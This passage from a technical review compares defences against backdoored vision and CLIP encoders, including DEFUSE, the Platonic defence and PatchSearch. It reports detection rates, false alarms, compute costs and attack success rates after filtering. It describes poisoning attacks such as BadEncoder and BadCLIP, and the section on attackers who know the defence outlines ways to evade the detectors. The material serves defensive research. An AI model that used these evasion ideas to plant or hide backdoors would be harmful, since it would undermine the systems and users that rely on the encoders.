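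These rates are a problem because most users will rarely see a trigger. If 10 of 10,000 pictures carried the *BadEncoder* trigger, DEFUSE would catch about nine of them but also flag around 1,700 clean pictures. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the best threshold from the typical similarity between pictures and their reconstructions, but their straight-line fit explains only about two thirds of the variation.

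The paper on the Platonic defence reports AUCs but no false-alarm rates. An AUC of 0.84, as for BLTO and *BadEncoder*, means a random clean picture looks more suspicious than a random triggered one about one time in six. A user can avoid this problem by using the denoiser to correct every vector, without deciding which are suspicious. The test on clean pictures suggests that this does not reduce accuracy.

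DEFUSE can also correct pictures by adding noise to each one and having the generator redraw it. This reduced the ASR from 95.2% to 8.0% for the poisoned captions and from 88.9% to zero for BadCLIP, but the classifier then got only 22% and 28% of the pictures right, respectively.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add faint noise to a triggered picture to make its reconstruction look more consistent. Chen and colleagues simulated this with 50 pictures, giving the attacker full access to the encoder, the generator and DINOv2. The AUC fell to 0.78, but rose to 0.90 when the defender added random noise to the altered pictures.

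The attacker might also poison the pictures that the defender uses to fine-tune the generator, but up to 30,000 poisoned pictures, about 3.3% of the set, had little effect. Chen and colleagues think the generator's earlier training keeps it from learning to redraw a cat from the vector of a banana.

In both tests the backdoor stayed the same. A more determined attacker could train the encoder to evade the defence, for example by giving a cat image containing the trigger a vector that still yields a cat-like reconstruction but falls just inside the region the classifier assigns to the target class. Such an attack would show how much room the detectors leave for vectors that produce plausible reconstructions but are misclassified.

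### Checking every picture or filtering once

A filter such as PatchSearch requires a search and a second training run, after which the encoder needs no further checks. Methods that check outputs add computation for every picture. DEFUSE has to run a large image generator for about 20 steps per picture. The Platonic defence needs less computation because its transformer processes only three short inputs. By a rough count, the two references and the 20-step correction together take as much computation as about six or seven extra passes through an encoder of ViT-B size.

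Training MoCo-v3 on ImageNet-100 takes about 51 million views, each with a forward pass and a backward pass that needs roughly twice as much compute. On that estimate, correcting vectors would take more compute than retraining after roughly 25 million pictures, which a busy service could reach quickly. For an encoder trained on billions of pictures, retraining would take so much more compute that correcting vectors could require less for years. A customer without the training data can't retrain the encoder.

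DEFUSE can also serve as a filter. In one test, 1% of the pictures were poisoned and each method could delete up to 10% of the data before retraining. Some versions added a poison classifier like PatchSearch's, here trained with the help of 10,000 clean pictures. The table gives the ASR in percent after retraining:

| Filter | Saha and colleagues' patch | Poisoned captions | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
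| None | 51.2 | 95.2 | 88.9 |
| PatchSearch, ranking only | 58.1 | 87.0 | 85.2 |
| PatchSearch with classifier | 0.9 | 93.0 | 76.2 |
| DEFUSE alone | 49.1 | 0.0 | 73.1 |
| DEFUSE with classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

DEFUSE alone caught only 44% of the patched pictures, although it had caught 85% in the balanced test, where it could flag far more than a tenth of the clean ones. With the classifier, both methods removed the patch backdoor, and PatchSearch's recall was 98.3%. That is close to what Tejankar and colleagues reported and well above the average in Qian and colleagues' re-run, though the clean pictures may have helped. PatchSearch therefore did almost as well as DEFUSE against patches in a visual encoder, despite being far simpler. It did worse against the attacks on CLIP, where it found at most 27% of the poisoned pictures even with the classifier.
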